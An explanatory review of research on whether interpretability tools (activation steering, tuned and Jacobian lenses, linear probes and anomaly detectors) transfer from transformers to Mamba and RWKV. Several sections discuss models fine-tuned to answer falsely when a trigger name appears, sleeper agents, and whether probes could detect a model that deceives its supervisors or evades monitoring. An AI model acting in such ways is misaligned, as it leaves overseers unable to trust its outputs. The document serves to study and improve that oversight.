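# Do interpretability methods built for transformers work on recurrent language models?

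## The models, the study and the universality hypothesis

Interpretability is the study of what information a neural network's internal activations carry and how the network uses that information to produce its output. Most interpretability methods for language models come from work on transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs), an older architecture, process text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and carry a fixed-size memory from each token to the next. Transformers had largely replaced RNNs in language processing, but two new RNN designs from 2023, Mamba and RWKV, perform about as well as transformers of equal size.

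In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), all at the research organisation EleutherAI, applied three methods designed for transformers to Mamba and RWKV. They found that the methods largely work without modification, with results similar but not identical to those on transformers. They did the study partly because future systems may run on new architectures, and a tool for inspecting or controlling models is less useful if it works on only one architecture.

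How surprising this result is depends on what the architectures have in common. They differ most in how they move information from one token to another.

### Attention and recurrence

A language model represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer computes three vectors from each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. For the output at position t, it takes the dot product of the query q_t with the key of every token up to and including t, turns these products into weights that sum to one, and averages the values with those weights. Leaving out a scaling factor, this is

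output_t = Σ e^(q_t·k_i) v_i / Σ e^(q_t·k_i), with both sums running over i = 1, …, t.

Attention gives a transformer direct access to every earlier token, but the model has to store the keys and values of all those tokens in the KV cache. The cache grows with each token, and total computation grows with the square of the text's length. Gu and Dao (2023) argue in *Mamba* that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress its context at all.

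A recurrent layer does compress it. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, give a schematic form of the update:

s_t = A_t s_(t−1) + B_t x_t

Here x_t is the layer's input at token t, and s_t is the recurrent state, the memory that the layer carries forward. A_t sets how much of the old state is kept, and B_t sets how the new input enters. The layer computes its output from the state and the current input, as y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t. Because the state has a fixed size, each new token takes the same time and memory to process, however long the text is. But the layer stores no copy of the earlier text, so it can't look up information that the state has lost.

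Older RNNs, such as the LSTM, also carried a state, but they passed it through nonlinear functions at every step, so they had to process training texts one token at a time. The update above is linear in the state, so a model can process all positions of a training text in parallel. This is much of the reason RNNs became competitive again.

### Mamba and RWKV

A Mamba layer passes information between token positions in two ways. A short causal convolution mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens just before it, and a selective state-space model applies a recurrence of the form above with coefficients that depend on the input. Earlier state-space models used the same coefficients for every token, so they could not store an important word and skip a filler word.

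Gu and Dao changed this by computing B, C and a step size Δ from the current token. The matrix A stays fixed after training, but it acts on the state only through exp(ΔA), so the rate of decay still varies from token to token. A large Δ erases the old state and writes in the current input. A small Δ leaves the state almost as it was. In the simplest case the recurrence reduces to

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t,

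where h is the state and g_t is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from x_t. Gu and Dao tested the change on selective copying, a task in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. With fixed coefficients inside the Mamba architecture, accuracy was 56.4%. With selective ones it was 99.8%.

RWKV stands for receptance, weight, key and value, the four elements of its design. Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), in *RWKV*, built each layer from two modules. Time mixing takes the place of attention. It has keys and values but no queries: the weight of an earlier token depends on that token's own key and on its distance from the present, and it fades at a learned rate w that differs between channels (the individual coordinates of the vector). Because the fading is exponential, the layer does not need to keep the old tokens. Two running sums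 are enough:

a_t = e^(−w) a_(t−1) + e^(k_t) v_t

b_t = e^(−w) b_(t−1) + e^(k_t)

The weighted average is essentially a divided by b, with a separate learned weight for the current token. The receptance then multiplies each channel of the result by a factor between 0 and 1. Both sums fit the schematic update with A_t equal to e^(−w), so the decay in this original version is the same for every token, whereas Mamba's depends on the token.

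RWKV's second module, channel mixing, plays a role similar to the MLP in a transformer, the small feed-forward network that follows attention and transforms each position separately. Unlike the MLP, channel mixing also blends in the previous token's input, as does RWKV's first module. Mamba has no second module and does this work within its single block.

Paulo and colleagues used two of the several versions of RWKV. The state is a vector in version 4 and a matrix split into several heads in version 5.

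### What the three architectures share

For all these differences, a layer in any of the three does the same thing with its result: it adds it to a running total. If h_ℓ is the vector at some token position before layer ℓ, then

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ),

where F_ℓ stands for whatever the layer computes. This running total is the residual stream, an idea that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced for transformers. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a prediction of the next token.

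Gu and Dao stack Mamba blocks with ordinary residual connections. *Exploring RWKV for Memory Efficient and Low Latency Streaming ASR* (2023), which applies RWKV to speech recognition, gives the layer as two additions, x′ = x + TimeMixing(LayerNorm(x)) and then x″ = x′ + ChannelMixing(LayerNorm(x′)), apart from a regularisation step used in training. LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size, acts on the input of each module and does not rescale the running total itself. Most recent transformers also use this arrangement, known as pre-norm.

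All three methods read from the residual stream or write to it, and none depends on whether attention or a recurrence produced the values there. This is the main reason to expect them to carry over to recurrent models. Paulo and colleagues make this argument explicitly for one of the three, the tuned lens, which they say depends conceptually only on pre-norm residual blocks.

Transformers have no equivalent of the recurrent state. The KV cache comes closest, but it has a separate entry for each token, while the state merges everything so far into one object. Wang and Reid describe the residual stream as local to a token and the state as a compression of the text before it. A method that looks only at the residual stream could therefore miss information that an RNN stores in its state for later use.

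### What the study tested

Paulo and colleagues define an RNN as any model that generates text left to right with constant memory and in time linear in the text's length. This definition includes Mamba and RWKV but not StripedHyena 7B, a model from the same period, which the researchers left out because some of its layers use attention, which scales quadratically with the text's length.

That exclusion matters more now than it did in 2024, because hybrids have become a common design for large open models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) presents two NVIDIA models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Super has 120 billion parameters, with 12 billion active per token, and Lightning has 30 billion, with 3 billion active. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), which covers the preceding generation, explains that NVIDIA combines the two layer types because attention layers are resource-intensive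 when their cache keeps growing during generation.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, is another hybrid. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory despite its name, and the other 24 use attention over stored tokens. None of these models is an RNN by the study's definition, but all of them have recurrent states. Wang and Reid cite Nemotron 3.5 Lightning as a reason to extend interpretability tools beyond the residual stream.

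The residual stream is also changing. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that each layer in Kimi K3 can weight the outputs of earlier layers differently instead of receiving their plain sum. Shared residual connections are a weaker reason to expect interpretability methods to transfer to a model like that.

The first of the study's three methods is steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. The authors also tried a variant of their own, state steering, which adds the vector to the recurrent state. The second method is the tuned lens, a learned affine map for each layer (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) that turns an intermediate residual stream vector into a next-token prediction. The third uses probes, simple classifiers that read one piece of information from a model's activations. The authors fine-tuned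 "quirky" models to answer wrongly when the prompt contains a certain name and correctly otherwise, then tested whether probes could still read the right answer from the activations.

No model went through all three tests:

| Method | Recurrent models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Mamba 2.8b, RWKV-v5 7b | BTLM-3b, Llama-2-7b-chat |
| Tuned lens | Mamba (790m, 1.4b, 2.8b), RWKV-v4 (several sizes) | Pythia |
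| Probes on quirky models | Mamba 2.8b | BTLM-3b |

(The suffixes give the number of parameters, in millions or billions. The Mamba 2.8b in the steering and probing tests is a different training run from the one in the lens test.)

The last row covers probing for hidden knowledge, the test that bears most directly on safety. The study ran it on Mamba but not on RWKV, so for this test, the claim that the methods work on RNNs is based on a single recurrent model.

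The comparisons also differ in how well they isolate architecture. Mamba 2.8b and BTLM-3b are close in size and were trained on the same dataset, SlimPajama, and the authors fine-tuned both on the same chat data for the steering test. The lens models were all trained on the Pile. RWKV-v5 7b and Llama-2-7b-chat are similar in size but were trained differently, so a difference between them could easily come from something other than recurrence.

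The preprint dates from April 2024. A revised version appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings on 11 April 2025, in the AI alignment track, under the slightly different title *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* The experiments and conclusions are the same. Paulo and colleagues added a description of the states they steered, explaining that each Mamba block has two, one for the convolution and one for the state-space model. They also corrected a caption that had given Llama 2's size as 3b.

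### The universality hypothesis

A tool may work on two very different architectures because the networks have learned similar things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed a general version of this idea, which they called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They use "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to something meaningful, such as a curve at a certain angle. A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them, which together carry out a computation.

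"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (Olah et al., 2020) describes the universality hypothesis as "deliberately speculative". Olah and his colleagues worked on image recognition, where they had found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. For language, the hypothesis predicts that a transformer and an RNN trained on similar text will develop similar features and circuits, even though the transformer uses attention and the RNN uses a recurrent state.

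It helps to separate three claims here, because evidence for a weaker one can easily pass for evidence for a stronger one.

The weakest form of the universality hypothesis is that the same methods work on different models. Paulo and colleagues fitted every steering vector, lens and probe separately for each model. If one probe finds the right answer in Mamba and another finds it in BTLM, both models hold that information in a form that a simple classifier can extract. That is a real similarity, but the two probes may rely on quite different features, and the procedure would not reveal this.

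A stronger claim is that the models learn the same features. Supporting it requires extracting features from both models and showing that they match, for instance that they respond to the same passages of text.

The strongest claim is that different models learn the same circuits. This goes further than saying they learn the same features, because two models could compute the same feature in different ways. Induction is a useful test case. If "Harry Potter" has occurred earlier in a text, a model should predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". In transformers, two attention heads (parallel units within attention layers) work together to do this. Mamba has no attention heads, but Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on the task with sequences of 256 tokens, and it still solved the task perfectly on sequences of a million tokens. Mamba must therefore use different parts, but we can't tell from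 its behaviour whether the steps are the same at some more abstract level.

The ranking of the last two claims is not standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines weak universality as models converging on the same algorithms, possibly with different internal representations, and strong universality as the representations themselves converging. This order looks reversed mostly because of a disagreement about what counts as a circuit. A circuit in Olah's sense is made of features, so two models that share a circuit must also share its features. They can share an algorithm without sharing features if the algorithm is described abstractly enough.

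The 2024 study directly tests only whether the same methods work on recurrent models. It did not match features between models, and it lists the absence of circuit-based tools among its limitations.

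## Reading predictions and knowledge from the residual stream

The tuned lens grew out of a simpler method called the logit lens, which dates from 2020 and needs no training. Both build on the residual stream update, h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ). If we apply it repeatedly, from layer ℓ up to the last layer L, the model's output becomes

logits = LayerNorm[h_ℓ + Σ F_ℓ′(h_ℓ′)] W_U, with the sum running over ℓ′ = ℓ, …, L.

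The logits are the raw scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which produces one score for each token in the vocabulary. The bracket contains what the residual stream holds at layer ℓ, plus everything that later layers add. The logit lens drops the later additions:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm[h_ℓ] W_U

Decoding the residual stream at an intermediate layer gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers contributed nothing. Doing this at every layer shows how the prediction changes through the model. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, where C might enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and reach first place only at the end.

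The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but not on many later transformers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) got no interpretable predictions with it from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. They also found that the logit lens systematically favours some tokens over others, compared with the model's final output. This bias was 4 or 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits.

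Belrose and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. The later updates may not average out to zero, in which case dropping them shifts the result. And a model may represent the same information along different directions at different layers, while W_U fits only the last one. The tuned lens has a learned correction for each problem:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The vector b_ℓ represents the average of the missing updates, and the matrix A_ℓ converts the directions used at layer ℓ to those used at the final layer. To train them, the researchers freeze the model and run it on ordinary text. They adjust A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the lens's prediction and the model's final one. Each map starts as the identity, so training starts from the plain logit lens. Training takes only 250 steps of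 about 262,000 tokens each.

The lens is trained to match the model's own final prediction rather than the next token in the text, so training does little to teach it anything about language that the model hasn't learned. The lens could still rely on patterns in the activations that the model doesn't use, so Belrose and colleagues ran a causal check. They found the directions that most affected the lens's output. Removing these directions from the model's activations tended to have an outsized effect on the model's output too.

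### What the lenses found in Mamba and RWKV

The derivation does not depend on how F_ℓ works, so the lenses should carry over to any model with pre-norm blocks, including Mamba and RWKV. The original 2017 transformer was post-norm, meaning that it normalised the total after every addition, so its final vector is not simply h_ℓ plus a sum of later updates. Paulo and colleagues consider it unclear whether the lens's picture of a gradually refined prediction fits post-norm models. They also note that the tuned lens drew on earlier work that used linear probes to get predictions from the intermediate layers of image classifiers with residual connections, so there was already some reason to think that the lenses did not require attention.

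Paulo and colleagues followed the 2023 procedure as closely as they could, training lenses on part of the Pile's validation set. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The tuned lens beat the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as in transformers. This is the study's cleanest positive result, since all the models compared had the same training data. It shows that a simple map can decode predictions from an RNN's intermediate layers. But they did not report a causal check like the one on transformers, so it does not show whether the RNN uses the same directions as the lens.

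In Mamba's earliest layers, unlike those of the other models, the lenses decoded the token the model had just read instead of a plausible next token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to tied embeddings. A language model uses an embedding matrix to turn each input token into a vector, and an unembedding matrix to turn the final vector into scores for possible next tokens. The Mamba models use one matrix for both, while the RWKV and Pythia models in the comparison use two. Before the layers have added much, the residual stream is still close to the input token's embedding, so scoring it against the same matrix tends to return the same token.

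At every model size, Mamba's tuned lens also had higher perplexity than those of RWKV-v4 and Pythia at the same fraction of the model's depth. Paulo and colleagues suggest the same cause. Recurrence is an unlikely explanation, because RWKV is recurrent too. But the matrix A_ℓ can move a vector away from the input token's embedding, so it is not obvious why tying should hurt a trained lens as much as an untrained one. GPT-2 also ties its embeddings, yet its early layers rarely decode to the input token under the logit lens. A Mamba trained with two separate matrices would settle the question, but the study did not include one.

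Belrose and colleagues found that in the transformers BLOOM and OPT 125M, too, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. So this behaviour is not specific to recurrent models.

### How the quirky models work

A lens shows the prediction a model is forming. If fine-tuning has made that prediction false, a lens that is trained to match the final output and works well will converge on the false answer. Paulo and colleagues therefore looked for patterns in a model's activations that track the truth even when its output does not. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. The hard part is finding patterns that still track the truth on questions people can't check.

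Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, built twelve datasets for studying this, along with the original quirky models, which were transformers. Paulo and colleagues used eleven of the tasks. Six are about capitals, hemispheres, science questions, sentiment, authors and whether one sentence follows from another. The other five are arithmetic. For each task, they proceeded as follows:

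1. They fine-tuned a copy of Mamba 2.8b to answer two-way questions, using LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. If the prompt contained "Alice", the target was the correct answer. If it contained "Bob", the target came from a fixed but unreliable rule.
2. They ran the model on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, recorded the residual stream at each layer, and trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from it.
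3. They applied the same probes to hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt and scored them against the truth.

They then did the same with the transformer BTLM-3b.

On Alice's questions, the model's answer and the true answer are mostly the same, so a probe could learn to detect either one. On Bob's questions they differ, and the probe will follow Bob's rule only if it has learned to detect what the model is about to output rather than the true answer. The switch from easy to hard questions imitates a supervisor who can verify simple answers and wants to trust the probe on difficult ones.

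The measure is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the ranking is systematically reversed.

On the subtraction task, Mamba's own output has an AUROC of 0.91 on Alice's hard questions and 0.21 on Bob's (the row headed "LM on BH"). As in Mallen and Belrose's original table, this row scores the output against the true answers, not Bob's. (If it used Bob's answers, 0.21 would mean that the model had learned the opposite of his rule.) So with "Bob" in the prompt, Mamba usually ranks a wrong answer above a right one. A difference-in-means probe, which uses the direction from the average activation for false examples to the average for true ones, scores 0.68 on the same questions. The probe can still find some information about the right answer, but it separates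 right answers from wrong ones far less reliably than Mamba's output does when the prompt contains "Alice". The probe does much better on the authors task. Mamba's output falls from 0.87 with Alice to 0.21 with Bob, and the probe scores 0.82.

### Probing results

The table gives averages over the eleven tasks. I took them from the study's appendix, which lists every task, because two figures in the main table look wrong. The anomaly columns are from a second test, described below.

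| Method | Probe, Mamba | Probe, BTLM | Anomaly, Mamba | Anomaly, BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| CCS | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| CRC | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

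BTLM's eleven task scores for logistic regression on contrast pairs (pairs of prompts that differ only in the proposed answer) average 0.71, but the main table lists the average as 0.52. That is BTLM's score on squaring, the column next to the average, so it was probably copied by mistake. The correct average is 0.05 below Mamba's 0.76, rather than 0.24 below. The main table also lists 0.82 for Mamba's LDA anomaly score, where the task scores average 0.79. Paulo and colleagues left both figures unchanged in the published version.

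With these corrections, Mamba's probes are still slightly ahead for all six methods, but I would not read much into the lead.

Nearly half of the gap for logistic regression comes from multiplication, where Mamba scores 0.83 and BTLM scores 0.48. On the same task, difference in means scores 0.87 for Mamba and 0.85 for BTLM. BTLM's activations therefore contain the information, but logistic regression failed to find a direction that generalized.

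The averages also include tasks that barely test for hidden knowledge. On capitals, science questions, sentiment and sentence inference, Mamba's own output on Bob's hard questions scores between 0.86 and 0.91 against the truth, so a probe could score well just by matching the output. Either Bob's rule is often right on these tasks or the fine-tuning didn't teach it properly. The most informative tasks are authors, addition and subtraction, where the output is well below chance. On these three, difference in means averages 0.74 for Mamba and 0.72 for BTLM, so the main finding holds. Paulo and colleagues also ran a comparison using only questions on which Alice and Bob disagree, and probes trained on Alice's questions still predicted the true answers.

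The probes failed in both models on two arithmetic tasks, modular addition and squaring, where their scores average about 0.5. For modular addition, there may have been little to find, since Mamba's output scores only 0.59 even on Alice's hard questions. Squaring is a clearer failure of the method, because Mamba scores 0.77 with Alice but no probe does better than chance with Bob.

CCS (contrast-consistent search) and CRC (contrastive representation clustering) are unsupervised methods that look for a truth-like direction without labels. Training CCS on all contexts instead of only Alice's easy questions lowered its average score to 0.54 in both models. On sentiment, Mamba's score dropped from 0.98 to 0.51. This is probably because mixed prompts contain other consistent yes-or-no distinctions, such as Bob's answer, and CCS has no labels to identify the relevant one. Choosing trustworthy examples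 therefore provided much of the supervision for CCS. CRC did much better, scoring 0.69 for Mamba and 0.66 for BTLM.

### Anomaly detection

The second test drops the question of which answer is right and tries to detect when the model is behaving unusually. For each example, Paulo and colleagues collected the probe outputs from all layers into one vector x. They fitted a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to the vectors from Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new example lies from it:

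d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the normal examples vary little. A good detector gives Bob's hard questions larger distances than Alice's, even though none of Bob's were in its training data.

Mamba did worse than BTLM with all six methods, by 0.02 to 0.06. With logistic regression, most of the gap comes from sentence inference, where BTLM scores 1 and Mamba scores 0.60. On modular addition, Mamba's detector reaches 0.97 even though the probes it is built from can't identify the right answer, evidently because it only needs to detect that something has changed.

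EleutherAI's *mad research update* acknowledges that a detector could get a perfect score on the original task by checking whether the prompt contains "Alice" or "Bob". The team replaced the two names with a varied set of names for each kind of behaviour and tested on names absent from the detector's training data. The same two-step detector did significantly worse on this version.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many other detectors on the harder version and found none that was effective across all models and tasks. The best average for Mistral 7B was 0.94, and the same method scored 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. Both models are transformers, yet this gap is larger than any between Mamba and BTLM in the 2024 study. Mamba's slightly weaker anomaly detection is therefore poor evidence of a difference between architectures.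 Paulo and colleagues used the original two names, so their results may also partly reflect how strongly a name affects the probe outputs.

### Knowledge hidden for other reasons

The probes for the right answer are less likely to rely on this shortcut, because the name alone doesn't reveal whether an answer is true. But a quirky model is still an easy case for probing. Its fine-tuning rewards certain outputs and doesn't push the model to make its activations hard to read. LoRA also makes a limited change to a model that could already do many of the tasks, so it is not very surprising that the original computation partly survives. The answer might be harder to read from the activations of a model trained against a probe, or one that had learned to deceive its supervisors.

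Johnston and colleagues draw a related distinction, noting that their models follow faulty heuristics and are not intentionally deceptive. They adapted a detector that had worked on "sleeper agents", models that other researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Their version used a probe trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements. It discriminated substantially less well on quirky models than the original had on sleeper agents, averaging 0.64 in EleutherAI's earlier results. If a method's performance can drop this much between two artificial kinds of falsehood, success on quirky models is weak evidence about real deception.

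Other methods have worked on a different kind of concealment. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They recovered it with techniques based on the logit lens and on sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a few directions from a large dictionary. This is encouraging, but the two experiments test rather different things, because this model has to use the secret to give good hints, while a model answering as Bob can follow his rule without working out the truth.

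*Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the quirky-model result as evidence that activations can contain correct answers when outputs are wrong, but instead of using a linear probe, it trains a second persona inside the model to report on what the model knows. Linear probes are simple and need little compute, and the Mamba result suggests that they work without attention. Their main weakness on both architectures is that they need examples on which the model represents the truth in the same way as it will when it deceives. In the quirky models, the name "Alice" marks those examples. With a model that conceals things for its own reasons, a supervisor would have to rely on questions with checkable answers, and the model might treat those questions differently.

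## Steering the residual stream and using the recurrent state

The difference-in-means probe finds a direction by subtracting one average activation from another. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the steering method in the 2024 study, computes a direction the same way, then adds it to the activations to change the model's behaviour. A probe can succeed by picking up information the model never uses. Steering is a stricter test in this respect because it works only if later layers respond to the added vector.

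### Contrastive activation addition

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) developed CAA for a family of transformers. An earlier method used the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, and it did not work consistently across behaviours. CAA averages this difference over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise.

The two prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end with opposite answer letters. In one question, developers ask the model whether it consents to being changed to use more slang. To get a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), one prompt ends with the letter for "yes" and the other with the letter for "no". The prompts are otherwise identical, so any difference between their activations at the answer letter comes from the choice of answer. Part of that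 difference will reflect the letter itself, A or B, but this should mostly cancel across pairs if each letter is the "yes" answer about equally often.

Paulo and colleagues write the steering vector for layer ℓ as

act_ℓ = E[h_ℓ | z] − E[h_ℓ | not z]

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at the answer letter, z means that the answer matches the behaviour, and E is the average over the dataset. They multiplied this vector by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and added the result to the residual stream. A positive multiplier should make the behaviour more likely and a negative one less likely.

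They reused the 2023 dataset, which covers seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, myopic reward (preferring rewards that come sooner), survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Before steering, they fine-tuned Mamba, RWKV-v5 and BTLM on OpenHermes 2.5, a chat dataset. Llama-2-7b-chat was already trained for chat.

### Steering results

Steering had the largest effect in the middle layers of all four models. The largest change in a behaviour's probability was 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. These figures are for different behaviours, so they can't be compared directly, but Mamba's response was also somewhat smaller for many of the seven behaviours. Steering hardly changed sycophancy or refusal.

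Steering also had a weak effect on sycophancy in a transformer, Llama 2 13B. Panickssery and colleagues found that the model gave the sycophantic answer a probability of 0.63 without steering, 0.56 with the vector subtracted and 0.60 with it added, so adding the vector lowered the probability it was meant to raise. Refusal was easier to steer in that model, with probabilities ranging from 0.56 to 0.86.

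In the larger pair of models, RWKV-v5 responded less to steering than Llama 2 for some behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. But positive and negative multipliers had more consistent effects across RWKV's layers, while Llama's larger responses did not always grow with the multiplier.

Training could explain this difference as easily as recurrence could. Llama 2 Chat's training included human feedback aimed at safety. That feedback could change how a model represents refusal, which is one of the behaviours on which the two models differed. Mamba and BTLM are a much better match for comparison.

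Even for that pair, two choices in the analysis make the effect sizes hard to compare, one of which is the choice of layer. For each multiplier, Paulo and colleagues reported the layer with the largest effect, whereas Panickssery and colleagues swept the layers once and then steered Llama 2 7B at layer 13. Picking the best of many noisy results overstates the effect, and more so in a model with more layers. Mamba 2.8b has 64 layers, while Pythia 2.8B, a transformer of the same size, has 32. If BTLM is closer to Pythia in depth, this procedure favoured Mamba, but Mamba's effect was still slightly smaller.

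The other choice is how strongly to intervene. Paulo and colleagues did not normalise their vectors, because activations differ greatly in size between models and vectors of equal length would not have equal effects. This is reasonable, but a multiplier of 2 then represents a different strength in each model. A fairer test would increase the strength in each model until its text became noticeably worse, then compare how far the behaviour had shifted. The study did not do this, and it did not include a control with random vectors of the same size.

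I therefore think the gap between 0.15 and 0.2 is weak evidence that Mamba is harder to steer. There is stronger evidence that CAA changes the behaviour of both RNNs without being adapted to their architecture.

### State steering

Paulo and colleagues then applied the same subtraction to the recurrent state s_ℓ:

state_ℓ = E[s_ℓ | z] − E[s_ℓ | not z]

The steering "vector" for the state has the same shape as the state, so in RWKV-v5 it is a set of matrices. Adding it to the state changed behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV-v5. Steering the state and the residual stream together slightly increased the effect, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. For the survival instinct behaviour in Mamba, where results were very irregular, adding the second intervention slightly reduced the response.

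The researchers suggest that steering the residual stream already changes the state, leaving less for state steering to add. The update rule s_t = A_t s_(t−1) + B_t x_t shows how this could happen. Suppose steering adds a constant vector v to a layer's input x_t at every token, and treat A and B as constants, with A a number between 0 and 1. After n tokens, the state has shifted by

(1 + A + A² + … + A^(n−1)) B v,

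which approaches B v / (1 − A). Real layers normalise their inputs and may compute A and B from them, so this is only a rough picture, but it shows that residual steering can build up a lasting change in the state.

There may also be a simpler explanation, since probabilities can't exceed 1 and a model may respond less and less as any intervention gets stronger. Two vectors added to the residual stream might also have a combined effect smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Without a test of this, the result fits the researchers' explanation but is only weak evidence for it.

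They also used state steering to change the content of generated text. They asked RWKV-v5 7b for a story about dogs and computed a steering vector as the difference between its states for two instructions, "Use French" and "Write in English". They added half of this vector to the state at the last token before the response, and the model wrote a story in French about a dog called Harry. A vector for the style of a text message rather than a novel produced a short post with hashtags at a multiplier of 1. At a multiplier of 2, the entire response was "U ok?", which matched the style but was no longer a story.

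These are selected examples, and the study gives no success rate. They do show that a single change to the state can influence a whole response, because the recurrence carries it forward, whereas ordinary CAA adds its vector at every token during generation.

Both RNNs tended to respond less to steering than the transformers they were paired with, although Paulo and colleagues had expected this compressed memory to make RNNs easier to steer. Using the state as well added only a little, and they conclude only that there is some evidence that it can make activation addition more effective. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied selected activations by a constant instead of adding a vector, which improved benchmark performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models.

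### Reading the state with a Jacobian lens

The 2024 study suggested that future work might extract predictions or hidden knowledge from the state. More than two years later, Wang and Reid did something close to this with the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) had introduced this lens for transformers, to find concepts that a model is poised to express in words even if it does not output them next.

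A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. This one describes how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t would change the final layer's residual stream at the same position or a later one, t′. Averaging over positions and about a thousand texts gives one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)], with t′ ≥ t

The lens multiplies an activation by this matrix and decodes the result as the logit lens would:

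JacobianLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

This method has almost the same form as the tuned lens, but its matrix is computed from the model's derivatives instead of being trained to match the model's final prediction. It also accounts for effects on later tokens. It ranks the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

For the recurrent state, Wang and Reid took the derivative with respect to s_ℓ instead of h_ℓ. Their main version includes the effects a change in s_ℓ has through later states. The matrices for s_ℓ and h_ℓ both produce vectors in the final layer's coordinates, so Wang and Reid could scale the two results to equal length and add them to get a joint reading.

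They tested the lenses on prompts that require an intermediate concept. One prompt asks what the US state containing the Space Needle borders to the north. The answer is Canada, and the intermediate concept is Seattle, which the prompt doesn't mention. The score depends on how highly the lens ranks the concept at its best layer. It is 1 if the concept always comes first and 0 if it never reaches the top 100. These are the results for Mamba-2 2.7B, from the second generation of Mamba:

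| Task | Tuned lens, residual stream | Jacobian lens, residual stream | Jacobian lens, state | Jacobian lens, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop questions | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Multilingual | 0.446 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.666 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Typo correction | 0.279 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

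The state gives better results than the residual stream on every task. When Wang and Reid shuffled the state's coordinates, its multihop score fell from 0.557 to 0.021, so the advantage doesn't come only from the state having more numbers to read. But part of the gap on order of operations comes from the Jacobian lens doing poorly on the residual stream. The state's lead on that task is 0.335 over the Jacobian lens and 0.129 over the tuned lens.

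Combining the residual stream and the recurrent state helps most on multihop questions, which suggests that each contains some information the other lacks. On order of operations, the state alone does almost as well as both together. Across the four Mamba models tested, reading both beat reading the residual stream alone on at least five of the six tasks.

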